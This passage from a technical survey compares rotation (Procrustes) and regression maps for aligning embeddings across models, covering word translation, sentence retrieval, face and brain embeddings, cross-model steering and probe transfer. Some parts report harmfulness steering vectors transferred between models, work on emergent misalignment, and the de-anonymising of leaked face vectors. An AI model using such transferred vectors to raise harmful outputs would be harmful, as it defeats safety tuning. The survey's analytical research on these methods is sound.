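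Chao Xing and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that least squares fits the map by minimising squared distance, but the search picks the word with the highest cosine similarity. They rescaled every word vector to length 1 and required the map to be a rotation, which makes minimising squared distance equivalent to maximising cosine similarity.

Because of this mismatch, a map with lower squared error can still select the wrong word by cosine similarity. Suppose the correct translation is at (0.8, 0.6) and a wrong one is at (1, 0). A rotation maps the source word to (0.5, 0.87), with a squared error of 0.16. Regression shrinks the second coordinate, which it predicts badly, and maps the word to (0.8, 0.25), with a squared error of 0.12. The regression vector has a slightly higher cosine with the wrong translation than with the correct one (0.95 against 0.94), so the wrong word is selected. The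 rotated vector has a cosine of 0.92 with the correct translation and 0.50 with the wrong one.

In 2017 Samuel Smith and colleagues gave another argument for rotations, that translation should be reversible. If W maps English to Italian and Wᵀ maps Italian back to English, a round trip multiplies each vector by WWᵀ. Every word returns to its starting point only if W is a rotation. In 2018 Artetxe and colleagues published a multi-step framework that adds optional whitening and re-weighting to the rotation.

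The methods so far need a dictionary, but later ones find the word pairs and the rotation together. Diallo and Fürnkranz write this problem as minimising

‖XQ − PY‖²,

where Q is the rotation and P is a matrix that reorders the target words to match the source words. If we knew P, Procrustes would give Q, and if we knew Q, we could match each word to its neighbours to get P. The algorithms alternate between the two, and a bad starting guess can lead them to a bad answer. The orthogonality constraint is useful here because an unconstrained map could reduce the error of a wrong matching by shrinking every word toward the average.

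### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour search has another problem in spaces with many dimensions. Some target vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many different queries, while others are the nearest neighbour of none. If one Italian word comes up as the translation of 50 English words, most of those translations must be wrong.

Hubs tend to lie near the average of the data, where they are moderately close to everything. Regression can make them worse because it shrinks the directions it predicts badly. The mapped vectors then differ mainly along the few remaining directions, so many queries look alike and return the same neighbours. A rotation doesn't shrink any direction, so the mapped vectors stay as spread out as the source vectors.

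One can also correct for hubs in the search itself. Samuel Smith and colleagues introduced the inverted softmax, which compares a candidate's similarity to the query with its similarity to other queries. A candidate that is similar to everything no longer has an advantage. Guillaume Lample and colleagues proposed a related score in 2018, called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

2 cos(xW, y) − r(xW) − r(y).

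Here r(y) is the candidate's average cosine with its nearest mapped source words, and r(xW) is the query's average cosine with its nearest target words. The second average is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and an average of 0.55 with its nearest mapped words, while the right translation has 0.55 and 0.40. The hub has the higher cosine, but the right translation has the higher CSLS score, 0.70 to 0.65 before subtracting the query's average.

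### Matching sentences across separately trained models

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* extends the test from words to sentences. It uses nine language models from the Goldfish family, each with 125 million parameters and trained on a single language. The models share an architecture but no text, vocabulary or weights. The nine languages make 36 pairs, or 72 if each direction is counted separately.

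For each pair of languages, the researchers collected about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted their maps on 80% of them and tested on the rest. A sentence's vector is the average of its token activations, weighted toward later tokens because these reflect more of the sentence. The table shows results for the models' final layer, and the maps ranked in much the same order at most other layers.

| Map | Top-1 retrieval, test sentences as candidates | Top-1 retrieval, all sentences as candidates | Squared error |
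|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine, with ridge penalty | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |
| No map | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |

The researchers' explanation is close to Xing's. All the maps minimise squared error, but retrieval depends on the vectors' directions. A rotation preserves every angle between source vectors, while the more flexible maps can reduce the error by stretching some axes and shrinking others, which distorts the angles. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

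This hypothesis is plausible, but some of the gap in squared error is unrelated to angles. The rotation had no overall scale factor, and shortening all its mapped vectors equally would reduce the squared error without changing any ranking. Noise may also contribute to the gap in retrieval, since the affine map estimates about 590,000 coefficients from roughly 4,000 sentence pairs. Fitting on many more pairs would help separate the two explanations, because the noise would shrink while any effect of the mismatch between squared error and cosine would remain.

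Retrieval can also succeed when a map misses most of the detail. At layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the Procrustes error was 79% to 93% as long as the target activations themselves. If the mapped and target vectors have the same overall length, this corresponds to a typical cosine of only about 0.57 to 0.69. But the target activations effectively occupy 43 to 67 dimensions. Among 5,000 unrelated vectors in 50 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with the query, so the right sentence can still come first. (Real sentences are often related, which makes the search harder than this.)

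The researchers also found that the remaining error was spread over 147 to 246 dimensions, with 88% to 93% of it outside the target's ten most variable directions. They argue that this leaves no concentrated error for a more flexible map to correct. That could explain why the affine map doesn't improve retrieval, but not why it makes retrieval worse.

### Distant languages

A rotation can fit well only if the two spaces have nearly the same shape, and they may not if the languages divide up the world differently. Chinese has separate words for a father's older brother and his younger brother, where English has only "uncle". A rotation sends the vector for "uncle" to a single point, so it can't match both Chinese vectors exactly. Differences in grammar can also change which words and sentences are close together.

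Among the Goldfish models, CKA is 0.82 between the English and German models but only 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones. It falls as the grammars become more different, with a rank correlation of −0.64 over the 36 pairs. No rotation can change CKA, so Procrustes cannot remove this mismatch.

Despite these figures, Procrustes at its best layer still found the right French sentence for 98.1% of the English ones and the right Arabic sentence for 92.2%, with all the sentences as candidates. Removing the orthogonality constraint did not help with distant languages, since the affine map retrieved less accurately for all 36 pairs at the final layer. However, these are small models trained on one recipe. The researchers also measured CKA between five models of about a billion parameters from different groups. It averaged 0.71, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences, but they did not compare the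 maps on those models.

### Patching a fact into another model

A mapped vector can be close to the right one without being useful to the model that receives it. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations while it runs.

They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saved its activation in every layer at the end of the country's name. They then gave the German model a similar German prompt about a different country. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the German model's activation for its country with the rotated English one. If the rotation preserves the information about France, the German model should become more likely to answer "Paris".

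This is a demanding test of the map because the researchers fitted the rotation on averages over whole sentences, then applied it without refitting to a single token in a different task. They used 30 countries, which gives 870 ordered pairs, and repeated the test with French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models as receivers.

A patch counted as a success if it raised the probability of the English prompt's capital. Rotated English activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of combinations, depending on the language. The receiving model's own activation for the country succeeded in 76% to 98%, which serves as a ceiling. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations succeeded less often.

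A patch counts as successful if it makes "Paris" more likely than before, even if the German model would still answer "Madrid", though the paper describes the patch as flipping the model's prediction. The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get high scores. With a fixed starting layer, the English-to-German rate was 80% instead of 85%.

The same maps worked to varying degrees for other facts. From English to German, the rotation succeeded 75% of the time for the country a city is in and 61% for the city a landmark is in. It succeeded 53% of the time for the continent a country is in, but random vectors succeeded only 5% of the time, so 50% is not always the right baseline. The rotation scored above the supposed ceiling for composers and inventors, but these results are very uncertain because each had only 56 combinations.

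The researchers also tried the affine map but left it out of their main results. According to an appendix, it made the patched vector so large that it boosted both capitals, often the original country's more than the new one's. A stricter score, which requires the new capital to gain more than the original one, was negative for the affine map. But the appendix gives no figures and doesn't report the stricter score for the rotation, so the two maps can't be properly compared.

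The vectors are probably large because single tokens can vary strongly along directions in which sentence averages hardly vary, and regression coefficients along those directions can be large and badly estimated. Rescaling each patched vector to a normal length would show whether the affine map gives the wrong direction or only the wrong length.

### Matching faces

Face-recognition systems compare faces by the cosine between their vectors, which makes them convenient for testing maps. In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) mapped between every pair of ten networks with different architectures and training data. They fitted each map on 11,856 images and then tested *verification*, in which the system decides whether two sets of images show the same person. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of mismatched pairs, the networks accepted 96% of true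 matches on average without mapping. When vectors from one network were mapped to another for comparison, the figure was 95% with a linear map and 91% with a rotation. They did not test ridge regression.

Two details of the method made it harder for a rotation to map the features accurately. The researchers did not centre the vectors, and 32 of the 90 maps ran between spaces of different sizes because two of the ten networks produced vectors with twice as many dimensions as the others. Even so, some rotations fitted on only 256 images worked almost as well as those fitted on the full set.

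In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) added ridge regression and tested retrieval as well as verification. They used four face-recognition networks and ten general-purpose vision models not trained to recognise faces. They centred the vectors and padded the shorter ones with zeros. For retrieval, they searched the target network's vectors for the nearest match to each photograph and checked whether that match came from a photograph of the same person.

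The table gives this top-1 accuracy for two experiments. In the first, the maps were fitted on 350 people from CFP, a set of posed photographs, and tested on the other 150. In the second, they were fitted on all of CFP and tested on LFW, a collection of news photographs.

| Source → target | CFP: rotation | CFP: linear | CFP: ridge | CFP to LFW: rotation | CFP to LFW: linear | CFP to LFW: ridge |
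|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| AdaFace → KPRPE | 78.0% | 83.7% | 81.5% | 94.5% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| KPRPE → MagFace | 76.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% | 95.1% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| CLIP → ALIGN | 94.6% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 64.7% | 60.4% | 61.7% |
| BLIP-2 → LLaVA | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| DINOv2 → ViT | 81.6% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
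| SAM → InternVL3 | 11.5% | 63.6% | 17.7% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Florence-2 → Kosmos-2 | 54.3% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 14.8% | 58.6% | 48.5% |

Within CFP, the linear map had the highest average, 87% against 74% for the rotation, but most of this lead comes from the last two rows. Over the first six pairs, the linear map averaged 90% and the rotation 88%. On the new photographs, the rotation was the best map for all six of those pairs, averaging 84% against 80% for the linear map. The linear map had evidently learned something about the posed photographs that didn't apply to the new ones.

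A rotation fails on SAM, a model for outlining objects in pictures, perhaps because differences between people account for very little of the variation in its vectors. A linear map can magnify those small differences, but a rotation leaves them small. A ridge penalty of just 0.1 cut accuracy from 64% to 18%, which supports this explanation. Ridge mainly shrinks directions with little variance, so the useful information must lie largely in those directions.

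Ridge might have done better if Rubab and colleagues had tuned its penalty to each pair instead of using 0.1 throughout. When they used only a tenth of the fitting data, the rotation and ridge still reached over 70% accuracy, while the plain linear map overfitted and did worse.

Their verification results also differ from those of 2021. For the face-recognition networks, the rotation gave a slightly higher share of true matches accepted at a 1% error rate. The two studies used different networks and photographs, and only the later one centred the vectors, so it's hard to say which difference changed the result.

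In both studies, mapping makes leaked face vectors less anonymous than they may seem. Someone with a few hundred matching pairs from two systems could map an unnamed person's vector into a system that has names. McNeely-White and colleagues did part of this by matching faces they had never seen across two systems they couldn't access.

### Matching brain responses

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) report the clearest advantage for regression in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*. They used functional MRI scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them more than once. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn scans into vectors, with similar vectors for repeated viewings of the same photograph.

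They then mapped the final-layer vectors of four networks into each person's space and searched for the matching brain response among the responses to 515 photographs held out from fitting. They compared ridge regression with a semi-orthogonal map, which extends the idea of a rotation to spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Random guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

| Source network | Top-1 retrieval, semi-orthogonal map | Top-1 retrieval, ridge |
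|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| ViT AugReg (images) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| MiniLM (text) | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The best scores were 0.51 for ridge and 0.29 for the semi-orthogonal map, but these come from different networks. For DINOv2 alone, ridge scored more than twice as high as the semi-orthogonal map.

The result was very different when the researchers mapped one person's brain responses to another's. Fitted on up to 485 shared photographs, ridge retrieved the right response 88.6% of the time, Procrustes 88.2% and plain linear regression only 77.2%. So with this little data, adding a penalty to the regression mattered far more than choosing between ridge and a rotation.

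Procrustes did well even without shared photographs. The researchers grouped each person's vectors into clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities to one another, and then alternated between matching and rotating, much as in word translation without a dictionary. This method reached 78%, and making the rotations consistent across all eight people raised it to 82%.

The two experiments used the same brain spaces and test photographs. The largest difference is that two people's spaces come from the same kind of brain data and encoder, while DINOv2's space comes from a network trained on a different task. The encoder may have made the people's spaces easier to rotate onto each other, because it includes a form of CCA, which tends to even out variances. The network-to-brain experiment also used far more photographs to fit the regression, which may explain part of the contrast.

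The number of fitting pairs per source coordinate can't explain all the differences between these studies. The Goldfish maps and the Florence-2 to Kosmos-2 map both had about five, and both comparisons used cosine similarity. Rotation did better on the Goldfish models, but regression did better by 38 percentage points on Florence-2 to Kosmos-2. The Goldfish models share an architecture and a training objective. Florence-2 and Kosmos-2 do not, so they may spread their variance in ways that no rotation can match.

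## Steering one model with a vector taken from another

Steering experiments test directly whether a mapped vector changes what the receiving model does, which retrieval scores don't show. Murphy and Brostow have run the broadest steering comparison of rotations and ridge maps, with language, image and video models. Neither map is better in every case, and which one does better can depend on the score used or the steering strength.

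### The Jacobian lens

Most steering vectors come from example texts. Murphy and Brostow instead use the *Jacobian lens* to compute a vector for each word from the network itself. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used this lens within single Claude models.

A language model has an output vector u for every word. Apart from a scale factor, the word's score is the inner product of u with the model's final activation. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the activations at an earlier layer. The final activation then changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the *Jacobian*, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in final coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier layer. (Vectors are columns here.) The word's score changes by

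u·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)·δ.

Among all vectors δ of a given length, the one that raises the score most therefore points along

v = Jᵀu.

A word's J-lens vector at a layer gives how much a push along each of the layer's coordinates promotes that word. Suppose the layer has two coordinates. Raising the first by 1 raises the first final coordinate by 1 and the second by 2, while raising the second by 1 raises only the second final coordinate, by 1. If the output vector for "dog" is (0, 1), its J-lens vector is (2, 1). A push along the layer's first coordinate promotes "dog" twice as much as an equal push along the second, although the output vector's first coordinate is zero.

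The Jacobian differs from text to text, and a change at one token also affects later tokens. Murphy and Brostow add up the effects on the current and later tokens, then average over positions and over 256 Wikipedia passages (128 for the largest models). The averaged matrix gives a vector for every word in the vocabulary. Matching these vectors by word across two models gives thousands of pairs without labelled texts.

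Because the lens is only a linear approximation, it was first tested within each model. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words, rising to 98.7% when the vector was added at a later layer. The lens also predicted how the other words' scores would change, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

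### From one language model to another

The main test uses 17 models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. Murphy and Brostow mapped only between models of similar size from different families, which gave 56 ordered pairs. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They rescaled every mapped vector to the typical length of the receiving model's centred activations and added it at nearly every position of 16 prompts.

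One score is how often the target word rises to the top of 2,500 candidates. The other, the side-effect score, is the rank correlation, across the remaining 2,499 words, between the changes caused by the mapped vector and those caused by the receiver's own vector. Each word's average change over all the steering vectors is subtracted first, so that words that rise whichever vector is used don't inflate the score.

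| Score | Depth in the network | Rotation | Whitened rotation | Ridge | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 53% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1 by definition |
| Side effects | 87% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1 by definition |
| Target word on top | 53% | 95.5% | not reported | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Target word on top | 87% | 96.9–99.5%, by model size | not reported | no better than rotation in 49 of 56 pairs | 95.2% |

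Ridge reproduces the side effects better, but the rotation more often makes the target word the most likely one. The second result is more informative at mid-depth than in late layers, where both maps raised the target's log-probability by 17.6 on average, multiplying its probability by about 40 million. An increase that large can make a very unlikely word almost certain, which leaves little room for one map to beat the other.

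Shrinkage could explain why ridge does worse than a rotation on the target word. Suppose the receiver's vector for "dog" is (3, 1) and its vector for "puppy" is (3.3, −1). The first axis represents animals in general, and the second separates the two words. A rotation that maps "dog" correctly raises the score of "dog" by 10 and that of "puppy" by 8.9. If ridge shrinks the second coordinate of the mapped "dog" vector to 0.4, it raises "dog" by 9.4 and "puppy" by 9.5, so the wrong word gets the larger increase. Both maps lower the score of "carburetor", at (−3, 0), by 9. The mistake would hardly change a side-effect score computed over thousands of words. Murphy and Brostow did not test this explanation.

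The whitening experiment helps explain why ridge does better than the rotation on side effects. A whitened rotation, which also corrects for each model's variances, closes nearly all of that gap and raises the cosine between mapped vectors and the receiving model's own vectors by 0.095. Removing each model's ten highest-variance directions lowers the cosine by 0.016, so a few extreme directions don't explain the gap. It remains unclear whether the rotation would keep its lead on the target word after whitening.

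The paper summarises these results as a rotation recovering 92% of the best linear map's steering. That figure is the ratio of the two side-effect correlations in late layers (0.72/0.78), so it does not measure the amount of steering recovered. The same ratio for the target word at mid-depth is 104%.

Every model's output vectors already place related words near each other, and a ridge map between these vectors alone, without the Jacobian, gets a side-effect score of 0.68. This is not quite comparable with the rotation's 0.72, because Murphy and Brostow scored it against the receiver's own output vectors instead of its J-lens vectors. The benefit of the lens is much clearer in earlier layers. At 20% to 33% depth, ridge maps score 0.44 to 0.48 between output vectors and 0.85 to 0.86 between J-lens vectors.

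Ordinary activations also work. When each word's vector was its average activation over text snippets ending in that word, the rotation scored 0.81 and ridge scored 0.89. Ridge's advantage on side effects is therefore not specific to the Jacobian lens.

### Changing the object in a picture

Qwen3-VL is a family of models that answer questions about images. The 2-billion-parameter version divides an image into 576 patches and computes a vector for each before passing the results to a language model. Murphy and Brostow worked out how changes to these patch vectors affect the answer, which gives each word a J-lens vector inside the image-processing layers. They then used 1,446 words to fit maps from four language models, three of which were trained only on text.

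The swap from dog to elephant adds the mapped difference between the two words' vectors to every patch of a dog photograph. The test covers 24 such swaps among 12 kinds of object, with 30 photographs for each swap.

| Strength of the push | Rotation | Whitened rotation | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every map | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Chosen separately for each map | 87% | not reported | 84% |

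At a strength of 1, the added vector would be as long as a typical patch vector. Murphy and Brostow chose the separate strengths using other objects, taking the lowest strength that came close to the best result. This gave 0.08 for the rotation, and 0.05 for ridge with three of the four source models. Ridge gets worse at 0.08.

With only 12 kinds of object, a lead of three points is too small to show that the rotation is better. There is clearer evidence that the rotation needs a push about 60% longer to match the other map, which would be a disadvantage where a long push causes damage elsewhere. Vectors from either map succeed less often than Qwen3-VL's own, which succeed 99% of the time.

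The main text also lists success rates of 84%, 77% and 77% as rotation results for the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. According to an appendix, these rates come from ridge regression, and Murphy and Brostow ran rotations only on the smallest version, so there is no evidence yet about how the two maps compare in the larger versions.

Some follow-up tests checked whether the vector changes how the model processes the picture or just forces a word into the answer. When two dog photographs were placed side by side and one half was steered, Qwen3-VL named the new object for that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 90% when a real photograph of the new object was put there. The model was also asked questions that did not name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. When the old and new objects called for different answers, the steered model's answer fitted the new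 object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering.

But the vector does more than replace the existing object. It still produced the new object's name 38% of the time on unrelated photographs, which contained nothing for it to replace, and 26% of the time on a blank grey image.

The relations between words also account for much of the steering effect, whatever model they come from. Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors computed from how often words occur together in text. Rotated GloVe vectors changed the answer 51% of the time, compared with 74% for J-lens maps reduced to 300 dimensions.

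They tried the same kind of swap in SDXL, which generates images from text. SDXL turns the prompt into vectors with two CLIP text encoders, and they fitted five maps into different parts of this representation. They then gave SDXL prompts such as "a photo of a wardrobe" while steering from "wardrobe" to "fish". They used another vision network to determine which of 40 kinds of object each image most resembled.

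Vectors mapped by the rotation produced the new object in 55% of images, compared with 60% for the whitened rotation, 66% for ridge and 89% for SDXL's own vectors. On another 229 kinds of object, the rates fell to 26% for the rotation and 32% for ridge.

Murphy and Brostow used the same steering strength for every map in SDXL, and they chose it by testing a ridge map. That strength may have been too weak for the rotation, because in Qwen3-VL a strength that suited ridge was too weak for the rotation. Tuning the strength separately for each map would show how much of ridge's lead remains.

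### Classifiers trained without text

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which may have brought their features closer to those of language models. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 vision transformers trained without any text, only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. Each class has an output vector, which the Jacobian lens can pull back to an earlier layer. The researchers then used the class names to pair these vectors with those of 23 language models.

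Maps in both directions were fitted on fewer than 600 class names and tested on 120 others, with close relatives of the test classes left out of the fit. The score is the rise in the target class's log-odds relative to the other classes.

| Direction | Rotation | Ridge | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

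A rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 20, and the effect was positive for all 437 combinations of models in both directions. The rotation had 84% to 85% of ridge's effect but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vector, and ridge did little better. The main limit is therefore how much any linear map can transfer from so few pairs of such different networks, not the choice between these two maps.

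The transferred content is also rather general. Neighbouring classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, shared about two thirds of the rise. For example, a push toward one breed of dog would also raise other breeds. The target beat all its neighbours in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

Ordinary activations rotated into the language models raised the target by about 3.0, almost the same as the rotated J-lens vectors. They recovered a larger share of the receiver's own effect, 44%, because the receiver's own activation vector had a smaller effect (6.89) than its J-lens vector.

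The rotation performed best relative to ridge on video models. Murphy and Brostow mapped between classifiers that recognise actions such as playing the guitar, fitting on 318 actions and testing on 80. Over 30 ordered pairs of models, the rotation had 98% of ridge's effect, and between transformers it did slightly better than ridge. Some pairs included a convolutional network, whose architecture is quite different from a transformer's. Depending on the type of pair, the mapped vector made the intended action the top prediction for an average of about half to two thirds of clips, while a rotation fitted on shuffled actions did so for at most 0.2%. VideoMAE was the hardest model to steer, with rates of 12% to 37% depending on the source model.

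Many of those actions are recognisable from a single frame, so a repeat of the test used actions where the order of the frames matters, such as pushing something from left to right. The rotation was again about as good as ridge. One of the models was V-JEPA 2, whose main network had learned to predict hidden parts of videos without labels, although the classifier on top of it had been trained on the actions.

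### From single words to character traits

People usually want to steer toward something broader than a word. In an appendix, Murphy and Brostow tested seven *persona vectors*, which represent character traits, using four instruction-tuned language models. They computed each vector from the average difference between activations over a model's replies, then mapped it into another model with a rotation. They fitted the rotation on activations for 6,000 single words, excluding words related to the traits.

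Across 12 ordered pairs of models, the mapped vectors moved every testable trait in the right direction. Their average effect was 57% of that of the receiver's own vectors, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%. This is a harder test than mapping held-out words, because nothing in the fitting data resembled whole replies written in character. It is also closer to how people use steering vectors. The appendix gives no result for ridge regression, so we can't tell whether the rotation was the better choice.

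### Studies that fitted other maps

Few other steering studies compare a rotation with other maps. Atlas-Alignment compares one with regression, but the regression had no ridge penalty. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) transfers a safety direction from a language model to image generators. It fits maps based on a singular value decomposition, ridge regression and a small neural network, using only harmless text and captions. The map based on a singular value decomposition is probably a Procrustes rotation, because Murphy and Brostow class this work as rotational transfer.

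Steering transfer with fitted maps goes back at least to *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), which steers with a matrix S that changes how a model compares its current state with each word's vector. To move S from GPT-2 Large to another model, the method fits a linear map H from the new model's word vectors to GPT-2 Large's, then uses HᵀSH. This treats states and word vectors as if they change coordinates in the same way, which preserves the inner products between them only if H is a rotation, and the method doesn't require H to be one.

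*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary least squares to map eleven concepts, including happiness, fear and corrigibility, between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper compares this map with no map and with a random matrix, but not with a rotation. With no map or a random matrix, the models chose more or less at random on questions with two possible answers.

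For seven of the concepts, the paper reports that mapped vectors outperformed the receiver's own in 31 of 42 cases, which seems almost too good. On answer probabilities alone, its table shows the mapped vector ahead in 19 of 42 comparisons, and many of the differences are tiny. For survival instinct in Llama 2, the receiver's own vector gave 60.00% and the two mapped vectors gave 59.95% and 59.97%.

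This agreement could come entirely from how they fitted the maps, because they fitted each concept's map on the same texts that define its steering vector. When there are no more texts than coordinates, least squares can reproduce the receiver's activations on those texts exactly. For these seven concepts, the steering vector is an average difference between those activations, so the mapped vector would then equal the native one.

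Huang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The table averages their results for the other four concepts over all pairs of models.

| Score | Unsteered | Native vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness, out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
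| Fear, out of 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Gendered terms (lower is better) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

The change of texts removed nearly all the effect on fear and over half the effect on happiness, but it did not weaken the effect of the fairness vector, shown in the last row. Huang and colleagues emphasise that their maps generalise, and report that steering failed to beat the unsteered model in only 17 of 216 cases. However, their table contains 108 comparisons, and in 22 of them the steered model did worse than the unsteered one. Texts about one concept may not cover the directions that another concept needs, and the pseudo-inverse sends directions missing from the texts to zero. A rotation fitted on the same texts would also lack data on those directions, which is a reason to use varied fitting texts whichever map one chooses.

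They also found that a vector from a small model can steer a larger one. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B made as many as 88% of Qwen2 7B's outputs harmful, although it made at most 54% of the small model's own outputs harmful.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit affine maps in both directions at once. They minimise squared error plus a penalty that applies when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover the original. A rotation between spaces of equal width would meet this condition automatically, but their models differ in width.

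One experiment used steering vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in another language, mapping them between the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two languages, computed from 100 translated examples. The mapped vectors worked nearly as well as vectors computed in the target model for some languages and hardly at all for others. Results were better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

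Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they transferred SAE features between two sizes of GPT-2. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. An average over many concepts can therefore be a poor predictor of how well any one of them transfers. Chen and colleagues did not compare their maps with a rotation in these steering tests.

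Some studies use ridge regression alone. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits ridge maps between model families to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on other tasks too. It counts a direction as specific only if random vectors, perpendicular vectors and vectors from the wrong source, all of the same length, each have less than half its effect. These controls would be useful in other studies too. Murphy and Brostow also describe *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), as using affine or non-linear maps, and they don't mention a rotation.

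A mapped vector can steer the receiving model even when it points well away from that model's own vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transfers emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. In pairs involving Ministral-3, vectors mapped with maps fitted on general photographs had cosines of only 0.39 to 0.49 with the receiving model's own vectors (angles of 61 to 67 degrees). The steering effect still transferred, so a low cosine alone would be a poor reason to reject a map. Fitting the maps on neutral faces instead raised the cosines to between 0.64 and 0.72.

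Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) covers all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), mapped vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The win rate records whether steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair, not how large the effect was. The three-point lead over native vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. Because that gap is so small, it would be hard to tell from win rates whether one kind of map is better than another.

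## Probes and steering vectors need different maps

Multiplying a steering vector by the fitted map carries it from one model to another, but doing the same to a probe is a mistake unless the map is a rotation. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a number. If you switch from metres to centimetres, a displacement of 2 metres, like a steering vector, is multiplied by 100 to become 200 centimetres, but a price of 3 dollars per metre, like a probe, is divided by 100 to become 0.03 dollars per centimetre.

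Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse even within one model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) treats measuring a concept with a probe and changing it with a steering vector as separate senses of "linear representation". *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues that the common practice of adding a probe directly to an activation is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

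Using a probe on another model without a map doesn't work either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates, so a probe from one runs on the other without an error. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried this on trivia tasks and got an average AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while probes used in their own model reached 0.97. Describing each activation by its similarity to 300 anchor inputs, instead of its raw coordinates, raised the cross-model figure to 0.94.

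### Deriving the two laws

This section writes activations as columns and puts the matrix on the left, which transposes the earlier convention. The map from model A to model B is then

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB,

where M_AB is the transpose of W. A second map, M_BA, goes from B back to A.

Suppose steering moves A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ. The corresponding activation in B moves by

M_AB(h_A + δ) + b_AB − (M_AB h_A + b_AB) = M_AB δ.

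The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes forward through the A-to-B map.

A probe w_A gives the score w_Aᵀh_A. When we use it on model B, we have only h_B, so we must estimate h_A from it:

w_Aᵀh_A ≈ w_Aᵀ(M_BA h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀw_A)ᵀh_B + constant.

The probe in B is therefore M_BAᵀw_A, which uses the transpose of the B-to-A map. The constant shifts every score equally, so it has no effect on AUROC, but a probe with a fixed threshold needs it.

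Chen and colleagues stated both laws in 2025 and used them to move whole SAEs. An SAE's encoder is a set of probes that detect features, and its decoder is a set of vectors that write those features back into the activation. To move an SAE from a small model to a large one, they passed the encoder through the large-to-small map and the decoder through the small-to-large map. Without further training, the result is mediocre. An SAE moved from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B version left 42% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as in its original model. But the transferred SAE can be a good starting point for training. Between two small Pythia models, starting from it cut the computation needed for a good fit by 30% to 50%.

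### What the wrong law does

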